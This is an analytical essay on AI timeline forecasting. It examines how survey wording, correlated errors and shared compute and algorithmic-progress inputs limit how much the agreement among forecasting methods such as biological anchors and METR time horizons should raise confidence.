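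People mostly quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but other evidence is consistent with it. 80,000 Hours quotes the HLMI date of 2047 in its review of timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes 2047 in its key findings and mentions the "full automation" wording only in a paragraph on the limitations of surveys.

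The survey team has done this too. When it announced the second survey in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), it led with the HLMI date and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out FAOL, which had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. The 2023 paper is more balanced and gives both dates in its abstract, though HLMI comes first.

It is reasonable to prefer HLMI, because more than twice as many people answered that question in 2023 and their opinions were less polarised. HLMI also assumes that science continues undisturbed, which makes it easier to compare with models that project computing trends. And the survey team can't have chosen the 2016 question to match Cotra's report, which came out four years later. But writers who compare methods already know the other forecasts when they decide which survey result to quote. Beside those forecasts, 2047 looks sensible and 2116 looks like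 a mistake that needs explaining. Nobody has shown that this is why writers quote HLMI, and Karnofsky did tell his readers that other questions had produced much later dates. Still, if writers quote the result that fits and mention the other only as a caveat, the survey will seem to agree with other methods more than it does.

### Can good survey methods or averaging fix this?

Much criticism of the survey concerns who answers it. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that 15% was a low response rate, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to over 20,000 people, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey.

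The known bias in who responds seems to have little effect on timelines. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Their share of respondents was therefore 16% lower than their share of invitees, a gap of at most 16 percentage points. Correcting for a gap that large would move the date earlier by roughly 16% of 11 years, or less than two years. There may be other biases that the team couldn't measure, but this one is much smaller than the effects of wording.

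The defence of the sample is therefore fairly convincing, but it doesn't solve the problem of wording. It makes that problem harder to dismiss, because a large survey with random assignment is well suited to detecting framing effects, and this one has repeatedly found the same two. AI Impacts accepts this and lists experts' inconsistency across wordings first among the survey's serious limitations. It responds by asking in several ways and combining the answers.

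Combining the answers works well if the two wordings push people in opposite directions by similar amounts. Suppose researchers actually think HLMI has an even chance of arriving in about 25 years, but say 17 when asked to name a year and 34 when asked to name a probability. The published figure of 24 years is then almost exactly right. But if 34 years is the better answer, the published figure is ten years too early, and if 17 is better, it is seven years too late. Averaging avoids an error of the full 17 years, though either of these errors is larger than the five-year gap of 2021. The HLMI date also averages over only one of the two framing effects, because the survey team does not combine the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

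Comparing one survey with the next avoids much of this problem, because the questions are almost the same and any constant effect of wording cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Even the people who gave probabilities in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so the researchers' expectations shifted whichever wording one prefers. Their forecasts for particular tasks shifted much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

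## When does agreement between methods confirm a conclusion?

Two methods can match because a writer picked a convenient survey wording, and wide distributions make some chance matches likely. But suppose several methods gave nearly the same date for the same milestone, and nobody had picked the results. Whether this should raise confidence in the date is a version of an older question. Scientists call a result robust if they get it again by different means, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what robustness proves.

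### Models that share a core

The argument goes back to the population biologist Richard Levins, who defended "robustness analysis" in 1966. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) calls his defence forceful and influential. Every model of an animal population simplifies, so a biologist with only one model can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" if the models all lead to the same result.

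The usual example is a model of predators and prey, in which a poison that kills both species leaves more prey and fewer predators. The simplest version assumes that prey never run short of food and that each predator's catch rises in proportion to the number of prey. Neither assumption is true of real animals. But biologists get the same result from models that change these assumptions, as long as predators still reduce the number of prey and prey feed the predators.

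*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) sets out the logic using a shared core C, changeable simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on, and a result R. If C combined with each V implies R, and the Vs cover every possibility, then C implies R on its own. In practice the Vs never cover every possibility, but the more of the plausible range they cover, the more confident a modeller can be that R depends on the core.

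Levins was replying to the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had pointed out that a result shared by several models must be true if one of the models is true. But the result may be false if all the models are false, as models usually are, or if nobody knows whether any is true. Orzack and Sober also denied that the models were independent. Schupbach (2018) explains why in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If the models' shared core may be producing the result, getting the result from one model makes it more likely that the next model with that core will give it too.

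Levins answered that most scientific models are partly true and partly false, and that robustness analysis shows what follows from the true part. He agreed that evidence for the core has to come from observation. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) argues that such results can be confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them. These replies justify only a limited use of the method. Suppose many models gave a date near 2050, and all assumed that AI improves steadily as computing power grows but differed in their other assumptions. Their agreement would be a good reason to think the date follows from the shared assumption, but not to believe the assumption itself.

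### Five methods that give the same answer

The philosopher William Wimsatt offered a more ambitious argument, in which agreement supports the conclusion itself. In Schupbach's presentation, we assume that each of n methods has the same chance p of misleading us, independently of the others. The chance that all of them mislead us at once is then pⁿ, which is about 0.24% for five methods with a 30% chance each.

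The chance that the conclusion is false also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI will reach a certain milestone by 2050. Five methods each answer yes or no, with a 0.7 probability of yes if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent yes multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds start at 3 to 7, so one yes makes them even, a probability of 50%. Five independent yeses multiply the starting odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which brings them to about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

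If the other four methods merely repeat the first one's answer, the four extra yeses add nothing, and the probability stays at 50%. Usually, though, nobody knows whether the methods are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that they are all copies of one another and an even chance that they are fully independent:

P(five yeses if the claim is true) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.434

P(five yeses if the claim is false) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151

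The first number is about 2.9 times the second, which raises the probability of the claim from 30% to only about 55%. That is much closer to the 50% for copies than to the 97% for independent methods, because the unanimous answer is itself evidence of copying. Five copies all return yes 42% of the time, compared with about 5% for five independent methods. Seeing all five return yes therefore raises the probability of copying from 50% to 89%.

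| Chance that the methods are copies | Probability of the claim after five yeses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a 10% suspicion of copying removes much of the support. It can also make imperfect agreement more convincing than perfect agreement. If four methods give a yes and one gives a no, they can't all be exact copies, and the probability of the claim is 84%, compared with 55% for a unanimous yes. Real forecasting methods are seldom exact copies, so a single no doesn't show that the other methods are independent. But the example shows why a very tight cluster of dates is a reason to check where the dates came from.

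### Is variety always better than repetition?

Most people would expect five different methods to support a conclusion better than one method used five times. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions, in which a hypothesis gains more support from repeated tests with a single instrument than from tests with several independent ones.

Here is a small example with the same structure as theirs. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it answers at random, returning a yes 30% of the time whatever the truth. With the same 30% prior as before, five yeses from five separate instruments raise the probability of the claim to about 90%. Five yeses from a single instrument raise it to about 98%, because a random instrument would hardly ever return five in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument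 is reliable.

The result depends on the assumption that bad instruments behave randomly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that if bad instruments instead have a systematic bias, agreement between separate instruments again supports a claim more than repeated results from one. If 30% of the bad instruments in the example always return a yes and the rest always return a no, five yeses from one instrument support the claim no more than a single yes does, and its probability reaches only 44%. Five yeses from separate instruments still bring it to 90%.

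A flawed timeline model is much more like the biased instrument. If it overstates how fast computing power will grow, it will give a date that is too early no matter how often it runs. This is a reason to prefer varied methods, though there are exceptions. Claveau found new difficulties when sources were partly independent, and a later paper, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) also points out that both earlier models treat an unreliable instrument's reports as irrelevant. That assumption is too strong for forecasting, where a model with one bad input may still contain useful information.

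In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare repeated measurement with calibration, which is one way to learn whether an instrument is reliable. A laboratory can calibrate a scale with a known weight, but forecasters of transformative AI can test their methods only on benchmark scores and other short-term results.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

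Schupbach thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on independence. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused the motion, but pollen of other shapes moved too. So did inorganic material, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. About eighty years later Albert Einstein attributed the motion to moving molecules in the water, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the long series of experiments in support.

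These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their set-up and a fault in how Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled all of them. They were useful because each one differed from the earlier ones in the way needed to rule out a particular rival explanation. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that it will give the same result, while a rival not yet ruled out predicts a different one. If the method then gives the same result, that rival is ruled out.

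Agreement from a new method adds more support when the rival explanation it rules out was more plausible. Suppose several forecasts agree, and a reader gives a 40% chance that their date is about right, a 40% chance that it is wrong and a shared input produced the agreement, and a 20% chance that it is wrong for some other reason. A method that doesn't use the shared input then gives the same date. In the ideal case, the new method was certain to match if the date is right and certain not to match if the shared input was to blame. If it had an even chance of matching in the remaining cases, the probability that the date is right rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. A reader who had started with 75% for the right date and 5% for the shared input would only go from 75% to 88%.

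Timeline methods fall far short of this ideal. A sound but noisy method can miss the right date, and an unsound one can land on the same wrong date by luck. Suppose the chance of a match is 75% when the date is right, 25% when the shared input made it wrong, and still 50% when it is wrong for another reason. The reader who started with 40% confidence in the date should then end at 60%, which is still a worthwhile gain from a single forecast.

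Schupbach's test also helps explain why agreement didn't protect the AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026. The match between the project's three yardsticks was some evidence that the choice of yardstick didn't matter, but it couldn't rule out a burst of progress that none of the three predicted.

Some rival explanations for the agreement, such as copying, could be true even if the date is right. But as long as copying could fully explain the agreement, the agreement gives little reason to believe the date. Ruling out copying restores the support the forecasts would otherwise have provided.

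The philosopher Margherita Harris doubts that Schupbach's account works for models. In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), she imagines a person who steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and reads 300 pounds on each. The person's weight explains the agreement because it acts on every scale. In her view, nothing similar connects the world to a set of models. In *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), she argues that a fact about the world can explain why models agree only if the models are adequate for detecting that fact, and not just by luck. She concludes that Schupbach's account fails for a large class of cases, in which scientists want to know whether a result holds in the real world and their models make incompatible assumptions about that world.

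Her objection applies especially to AI timelines, because an event that hasn't happened can't cause a forecast. A forecast can only track the date through present facts that also influence the date, such as the pace of research. Weather forecasts have the same limitation, but their long record shows that the models are adequate. For transformative AI, a reader who treats agreement as confirmation needs some other reason to think the methods can detect the date at all.

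### The precedent of climate models

Climate science has faced the same problem with much more developed models. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on agreement between models for confidence in their results. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement on an interesting hypothesis about future climate change makes the hypothesis likely to be true, justifies a significant increase in confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She found that the arguments she considered justified none of these conclusions.

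Agreement between models can support a prediction in three ways, each of which requires more than the agreement itself. To infer that a shared prediction is likely to be true, scientists need good reason to think that at least one of the models gets it right, since the rest would then be right too. For a significant increase in confidence, the agreement must be a good deal more probable if the prediction is true than if it is false. And agreement makes the evidence more secure if that evidence would still hold if a mistake were found in one of the methods. For example, if the biological anchors forecast turned out to rest on a bad estimate of the brain's computing power, a matching survey date would still stand, unless the surveyed researchers had relied on that estimate.

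Parker's verdict is about predictions and doesn't necessarily extend to everything that climate models show. Schupbach also describes the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that agreement among 14 climate models supports the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming. Scientists can compare models of past warming with measured temperatures. Forecasters of transformative AI have no such record, so their methods are in a weaker position than the climate models that Parker judged.

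Dethier, another philosopher who writes on climate models, describes Parker's conclusion as the apparent consensus, but blames the use of agreement rather than the models. Agreement on a hypothesis can be a crude summary. Two methods with medians of 2030 and 2058 agree that the milestone will probably arrive before 2060, and so do two methods that both have a median of 2045. Recording only the agreement discards that difference. Comparing whole distributions, and asking what would have made them differ, uses more of the information the methods provide.

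### How many independent methods are five correlated ones worth?

For forecasts that give dates instead of a yes or a no, a simple formula shows how much correlated error costs. Suppose n methods are equally accurate, and each pair has errors with correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent methods:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

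The formula comes from the variance of the average, which is the square of its typical error. If each method has error variance σ², the average of n methods whose errors have pairwise correlation r has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent methods has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

If five methods each have a typical error of 10 years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 10/√5, or about 4.5 years. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, the five methods are equivalent to only 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent methods, and their average is typically off by about 8 years.

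Nobody could see this by looking at the dates. A correlation of 0.6 results if all the methods share one error, typically 7.7 years, and each has an error of its own, typically 6.3 years. The shared error moves all five dates together, so it makes their average less accurate without widening the gaps between them. The visible spread is therefore only about 6 years. A reader who took the five for independent would divide that by √5 and conclude that the average was good to within about 3 years, when its typical error is 8.

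| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 5 methods | Effective number of 20 methods | Limit for any number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand methods would be worth less than two independent ones, because averaging removes only the errors that the methods don't share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this kind of ceiling in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low" and that each additional source can quickly become worth much less than the one before.

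The value of r for timeline methods is unknown, since measuring it would take many resolved forecasts of similar events. Other kinds of forecast give a rough range. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three older language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, even though three different companies had built them. For people in a crowd, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. At those values, five forecasters would be equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.6 independent ones.

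The error correlation of 0.77 doesn't prove that the forecasters copied each other or used the same faulty information. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The distinction hardly matters for deciding how far to trust an average, since an event that every method failed to foresee makes the average wrong just as a shared bias does.

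### What partly dependent methods still add

Adding a method reduces the error of a combined forecast much more if the new method's errors are unrelated to those of the others. If methods are each typically off by 10 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of four is typically off by 8.4 years, and adding a fifth of the same kind reduces this to 8.2. If the fifth method is equally accurate but its errors are unrelated to those of the other four, the best weighted average is typically off by only 6.4 years. That average gives the unrelated method about 41% of the weight, twice its share in a simple average.

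A method that ignores the usual inputs can improve the combined forecast more than a more accurate method that relies on them. With a typical error of 15 years, it would bring the combined error down to about 7.3 years, a bigger improvement than adding a fifth method that uses the usual inputs and has a typical error of 10 years. Two methods whose errors go in opposite directions can help even more.

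Agreement between methods that share an input can also strongly support a conclusion if good separate evidence supports the input, as Levins said of the shared core of biological models. Sharing an input weakens that support in proportion to the chance that the input is wrong, so a critic who finds a shared input must still give a reason to doubt it.

### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

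The same reasoning affects how to combine probabilities. Imagine five forecasters who all start at 30%, as in the earlier example, and each move to 50% after consulting one method and getting a yes. Their average is 50%, which would be right if they had all consulted the same method. But if they consulted five independent methods, their combined evidence supports 97%. The average doesn't account for each forecaster having seen evidence the others haven't.

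Pooled forecasts should therefore be more extreme than the average when the forecasters have different information, and stay near the average when they have the same information. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines the cases in between, where experts' opinions are dependent because they share some information. If the evidence is normally distributed and every pair of items has the same correlation, the effective number of forecasters determines how far to move the pooled forecast. With a correlation of 0.6, five forecasters are worth about 1.5 independent ones, so the pooled forecast should be about 1.5 times as far from the starting point as the average forecast, measured in log odds. In the example this gives about 60%, compared with 50% if the forecasters' information were identical and 97% if it were independent.

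The correction has to move the forecast away from the starting point, which can mean moving it toward 50%. Suppose two forecasters start at 10%, and independent evidence moves each of them to 30%. Their combined evidence justifies about 62%. A rule that pushed forecasts away from 50% by the same factor would instead lower the 30% to about 16%. People disagree about the starting point for transformative AI, so they can accept the same five forecasts and still disagree about whether to raise or lower the pooled probability.

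When forecasts spread probability over many years, making the pooled forecast more extreme usually means narrowing it. If five forecasters had independent evidence for 2045, the pooled range around that year could be much narrower than any of their individual ranges. If all five had relied on the same evidence, the pooled range should be about as wide as each forecaster's own. The spread of their medians doesn't show which case applies, because forecasters who have seen each other's numbers may also cluster without having learned anything new.

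## Do the methods rest on the same compute and capability trends?

A pooled forecast should narrow more when its methods draw on different evidence, and most of the formal models did not. These models estimate how much effective compute a transformative model would need, then project when developers will have that much. They estimate the requirement in different ways but rely on similar projections, so a mistake in the projection moves all their dates in the same direction. Cotra made such a mistake in the biological anchors report, and Tom Davidson repeated it in a model that uses the same method.

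### What went wrong with biological anchors

By early 2026, few forecasters who expected current methods to succeed still gave dates in the 2050s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examined why Cotra's report was so far from current opinion. He thinks most of its assumptions held up. AI improved largely because developers built enormous data centres, and effective compute proved a workable measure of progress. But by his account, Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute. Her inputs implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as much as Cotra had expected from computation and algorithms together, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0.

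Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but according to Epoch AI's measurements, they improved by about 200% a year. She also left out the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller error.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They retrained six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise directly for a model that nobody has trained yet. But later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and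 hard tasks, and matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^35, twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

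| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Cotra's growth in computation, with Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Cotra's growth in computation, with the measured rate for algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Measured rates for both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years. The calculation assumes constant growth, but Cotra expected spending to slow once a single training run cost 1% of GDP. That is partly why her median was in the 2050s rather than 2042.

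A tenfold mistake about the requirement would matter much less, moving the date by less than two years at the slower growth rate and about one year at the faster. Yet much of the criticism at the time was about the requirement, including an anchor that counted all the computation in the brains of nematode worms over the course of evolution. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper, but mentioned it almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that Cotra had treated the growth rates as fixed values when they were uncertain. Her distribution was wide mainly because the anchors differed, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

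### Later models with the same inputs

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which is separate from his outside-view prior, takes the requirement from Cotra's method and adds a feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, explains that Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of them and one that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which increases effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks.

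Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, though the AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings. Both dates were still based on slow growth in effective compute. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into the model and got a date of about 2030. Crox also lowered the requirement, although Alexander presents the new date as the result of correcting the growth rates. The new rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied a requirement about 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. The better-measured rates therefore account for roughly half of the shift, and the rest depends on a judgement about what existing AI could do.

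Epoch AI's Direct Approach relies on scaling laws rather than a comparison with the brain. These laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training computation grows. Epoch AI uses them to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing is hard to tell from a human's over a long piece of work. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the target is human-level performance on a transformative task. But to turn this compute requirement into a date, Epoch AI still has to project spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, as Cotra did.

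The AI Futures Project gets its requirement from a third source, METR's time horizons, which its forecasters regard as better evidence than comparisons with the brain. They then also project growth in effective compute. The August 2026 version of their model used the same projection with all three of its yardsticks for an Automated Coder, so the match between the three dates was not evidence that the projection was right.

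Fast growth in effective compute also makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose two modellers disagree by a factor of 10,000 about how much effective compute transformative AI needs. Their dates are about seven years apart if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than four years apart if it grows 10.7-fold. Forecasts could therefore converge because measured growth is faster, without anyone learning more about the requirement.

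### The computation behind METR's trend

A forecaster needs only test results and release dates to extend METR's time-horizon trend, with no assumptions about chips or algorithms. But developers produced those results by training each generation of models with far more compute than the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that OpenAI's time horizons and its research compute both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate.

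They explain the match in two steps. Time horizons depend on effective compute, and so on both training computation and algorithms. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, and experiments also take computation. Growth in computation therefore lengthens time horizons twice, once through bigger training runs and once through better algorithms. If training and experiments get steady shares of the total, the relation is:

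r_H = ε(r_C + r_A) and r_A = k · r_C, so r_H = ε(1 + k) · r_C

Here r_H, r_C and r_A are the exponential growth rates of the time horizon, computation and algorithmic efficiency. ε is how strongly time horizons respond to effective compute, and k is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for k at OpenAI, which makes r_H about 0.89 times r_C. If computation grows 3.5-fold a year, time horizons should grow about 3.0-fold, not far from the 3.4-fold growth implied by a doubling every 207 days.

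A match between two smooth curves is weak evidence that one causes the other, since many things grew exponentially in those years. So Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers used nearly the same algorithms for every model in a family. Time horizons, most of them estimated from other benchmarks, rose almost linearly with training computation on a logarithmic scale. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided the computation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

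Other evidence suggests a looser link between compute and capability. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, points out that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 although compute growth did not speed up. It attributes this to companies finding new training methods, such as larger-scale reinforcement learning, that improved the models while using a fraction of the total training compute. If companies keep finding such methods, METR's trend depends less on compute than the earlier years suggest.

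### The same charts on everyone's screen

Compute and capability trends can influence surveyed researchers and platform forecasters even if they don't calculate with growth rates. Teams in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament wrote down the reasons for their forecasts. In Hadshar's summary, the reasons for early dates include impressive recent progress and the possibility that scaling laws will hold. One team mentioned "bigger models, more complex algorithms, faster hardware". Other teams looked at the same trends and argued that they couldn't last, or that developers would run out of training data. Forecasters who look at the same data can still disagree, but if the data is misleading, it can mislead many of them at once.

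METR's graph has since become the most prominent of these charts. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. They moved to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026 partly because of a new version of the measurements and results from three new models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) weighs an extrapolation of the same results in judging the chance of full automation by 2033, although other evidence from 2025 pointed the other way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* presents the graph as its second piece of evidence, after AI revenue. Even Ajeya Cotra now forecasts with time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she recalls making predictions for 2026 in January and finding by early March that those for software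 engineering were already much too conservative.

There is much less evidence about the AI researchers in the large surveys. The AI Futures Project doubts that most had thought much about forecasting, and many may have just reacted to the latest models. If so, their answers would still depend on compute and algorithms, which produced those models, but they would not share a particular growth rate with Cotra's forecast.

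The table shows which inputs each method uses. "Indirectly" means that the input helped produce the trend the forecaster extends, but the forecaster doesn't enter a figure for the input itself.

| Method | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Measured capability trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Yes | Yes, partly produced by the model | Not originally; Crox added a judgement about current abilities |
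| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Yes | Yes | Scaling laws for predicting text |
| METR's time-horizon trend | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Unknown, probably informal | Unknown, probably informal | Unknown, probably informal |
| Platform forecasters and superforecasters | Informal, varies by person | Informal, varies by person | Informal, varies by person |
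| Davidson's outside-view prior, counting years | None | None | None |

The first five methods all depend on growth in computation and algorithms. Only the prior in the last row clearly uses none of the three inputs, and some versions of it count computation instead of years.

### Cotra's model with other people's inputs

The same 2022 tournament tested how far judgement-based forecasts follow the compute models. About 30 superforecasters predicted some of the quantities that Cotra's model takes as inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran her model with their predictions but kept her estimate of how much computation was needed. It later asked 78 superforecasters directly about general AI and transformative AI. Hadshar reports both sets of results.

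| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | – | 78% |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 35% | 61% |
| Superforecasters asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that general AI exists | 1% | 21% | – | 75% |
| Superforecasters asked directly about general AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally large change | – | – | 13% | – |
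| Superforecasters asked directly about transformative AI, meaning world output 15% above its previous record | – | – | 3.8% | – |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median was about 2080, about thirty years later than with Cotra's. The requirement stayed the same, so the whole shift came from slower expected growth. Cotra had also expected too little growth, so the superforecasters, despite their excellent records on ordinary questions, seem to have made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

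When asked directly, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than the model produced from their inputs. Their 13% for general AI by 2070 is little more than a third of the model's figure, and their 3.8% for transformative AI is about a ninth. News can't explain the gap, because the direct questions came after the tournament and mostly after the release of ChatGPT, which should have raised the answers. The superforecasters evidently didn't reach their direct estimates by doing Cotra's calculation.

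This is some evidence against the idea that every forecast is a copy of the compute models. But the questions differ a good deal. Cotra's model gives the chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative model, and a person could accept that chance and still doubt that world output would jump by 15% in a year. Hadshar also warns against treating the model's output as the forecasters' own view, because the model contains many assumptions they never endorsed. The direct answers weren't very consistent either, since the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of such a jump by 2100, slightly lower than their chance of one by 2070.

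On the question about Bostrom, superforecasters gave a probability of 21% by 2050, close to the compute model's 20%. A writer who compared only those two numbers could conclude that the superforecasters' judgement confirmed the model.

### What if computing power grows more slowly?

We can see which forecasts share an input by changing it and checking which dates move. Compute growth, for example, may well slow around 2030, because training runs could become too expensive or developers could run short of chips and electricity.

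Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's trend. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. If growth in time horizons slows in proportion, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. This delay is longer because 80% horizons are shorter, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow years. If the flattening at the top of their data is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

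Biological anchors behave the same way. In the illustration with twelve orders of magnitude, effective compute growing 10.7 times a year from 2020 covers more than ten of them by 2030. If the exponential growth rate halves from 2030, the date moves only from late 2031 to 2033. But if the requirement is sixteen orders of magnitude, the date moves from mid-2035 to 2041. A slowdown hardly changes forecasts that transformative AI will arrive very soon but adds many years to later ones, so it would spread the compute-based forecasts further apart as well as making them later.

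In Davidson's takeoff model and the AI Futures Project's model, slower growth in computation also delays the date, but AI that speeds up research can make up part of the loss. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for the majority of the progress. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that computation limits experiments and that extra research labour, human or AI, can't replace it. When they add human researchers to the formula, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this calculation doesn't cover the most important case, in which AI can do the work of far more researchers than any company could hire. Kwa and colleagues take a middle position, expecting limits on computation to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the difference. They also think AI will probably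 do a substantial share of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

Newer models still depend on these trends. METR's simplified model from February 2026 gives a median date of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research, assuming that computation and algorithms keep improving at current rates. If progress slowed, surveyed researchers and platform forecasters would each have to decide how much that mattered, and some had probably allowed for a slowdown already. The simple version of Davidson's outside-view prior would not change.

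### When is a shared input harmless?

Defenders of the compute-based models can reply that the models share these inputs for a good reason. If computation drives AI progress, any competent forecast has to use it, and leaving it out for the sake of independence would make little sense. On this view, sharing the input does no harm as long as there is good evidence that computation drives progress.

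The reply is strongest for computation. Researchers can estimate the size of past training runs from chips, spending and training time, and Cotra's projections of spending and prices held up well over six years. Alexander argues that scaling laws have mostly held too. The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families shows that more computation improves models even when algorithms hardly change, which a match between two trends over time could not have shown.

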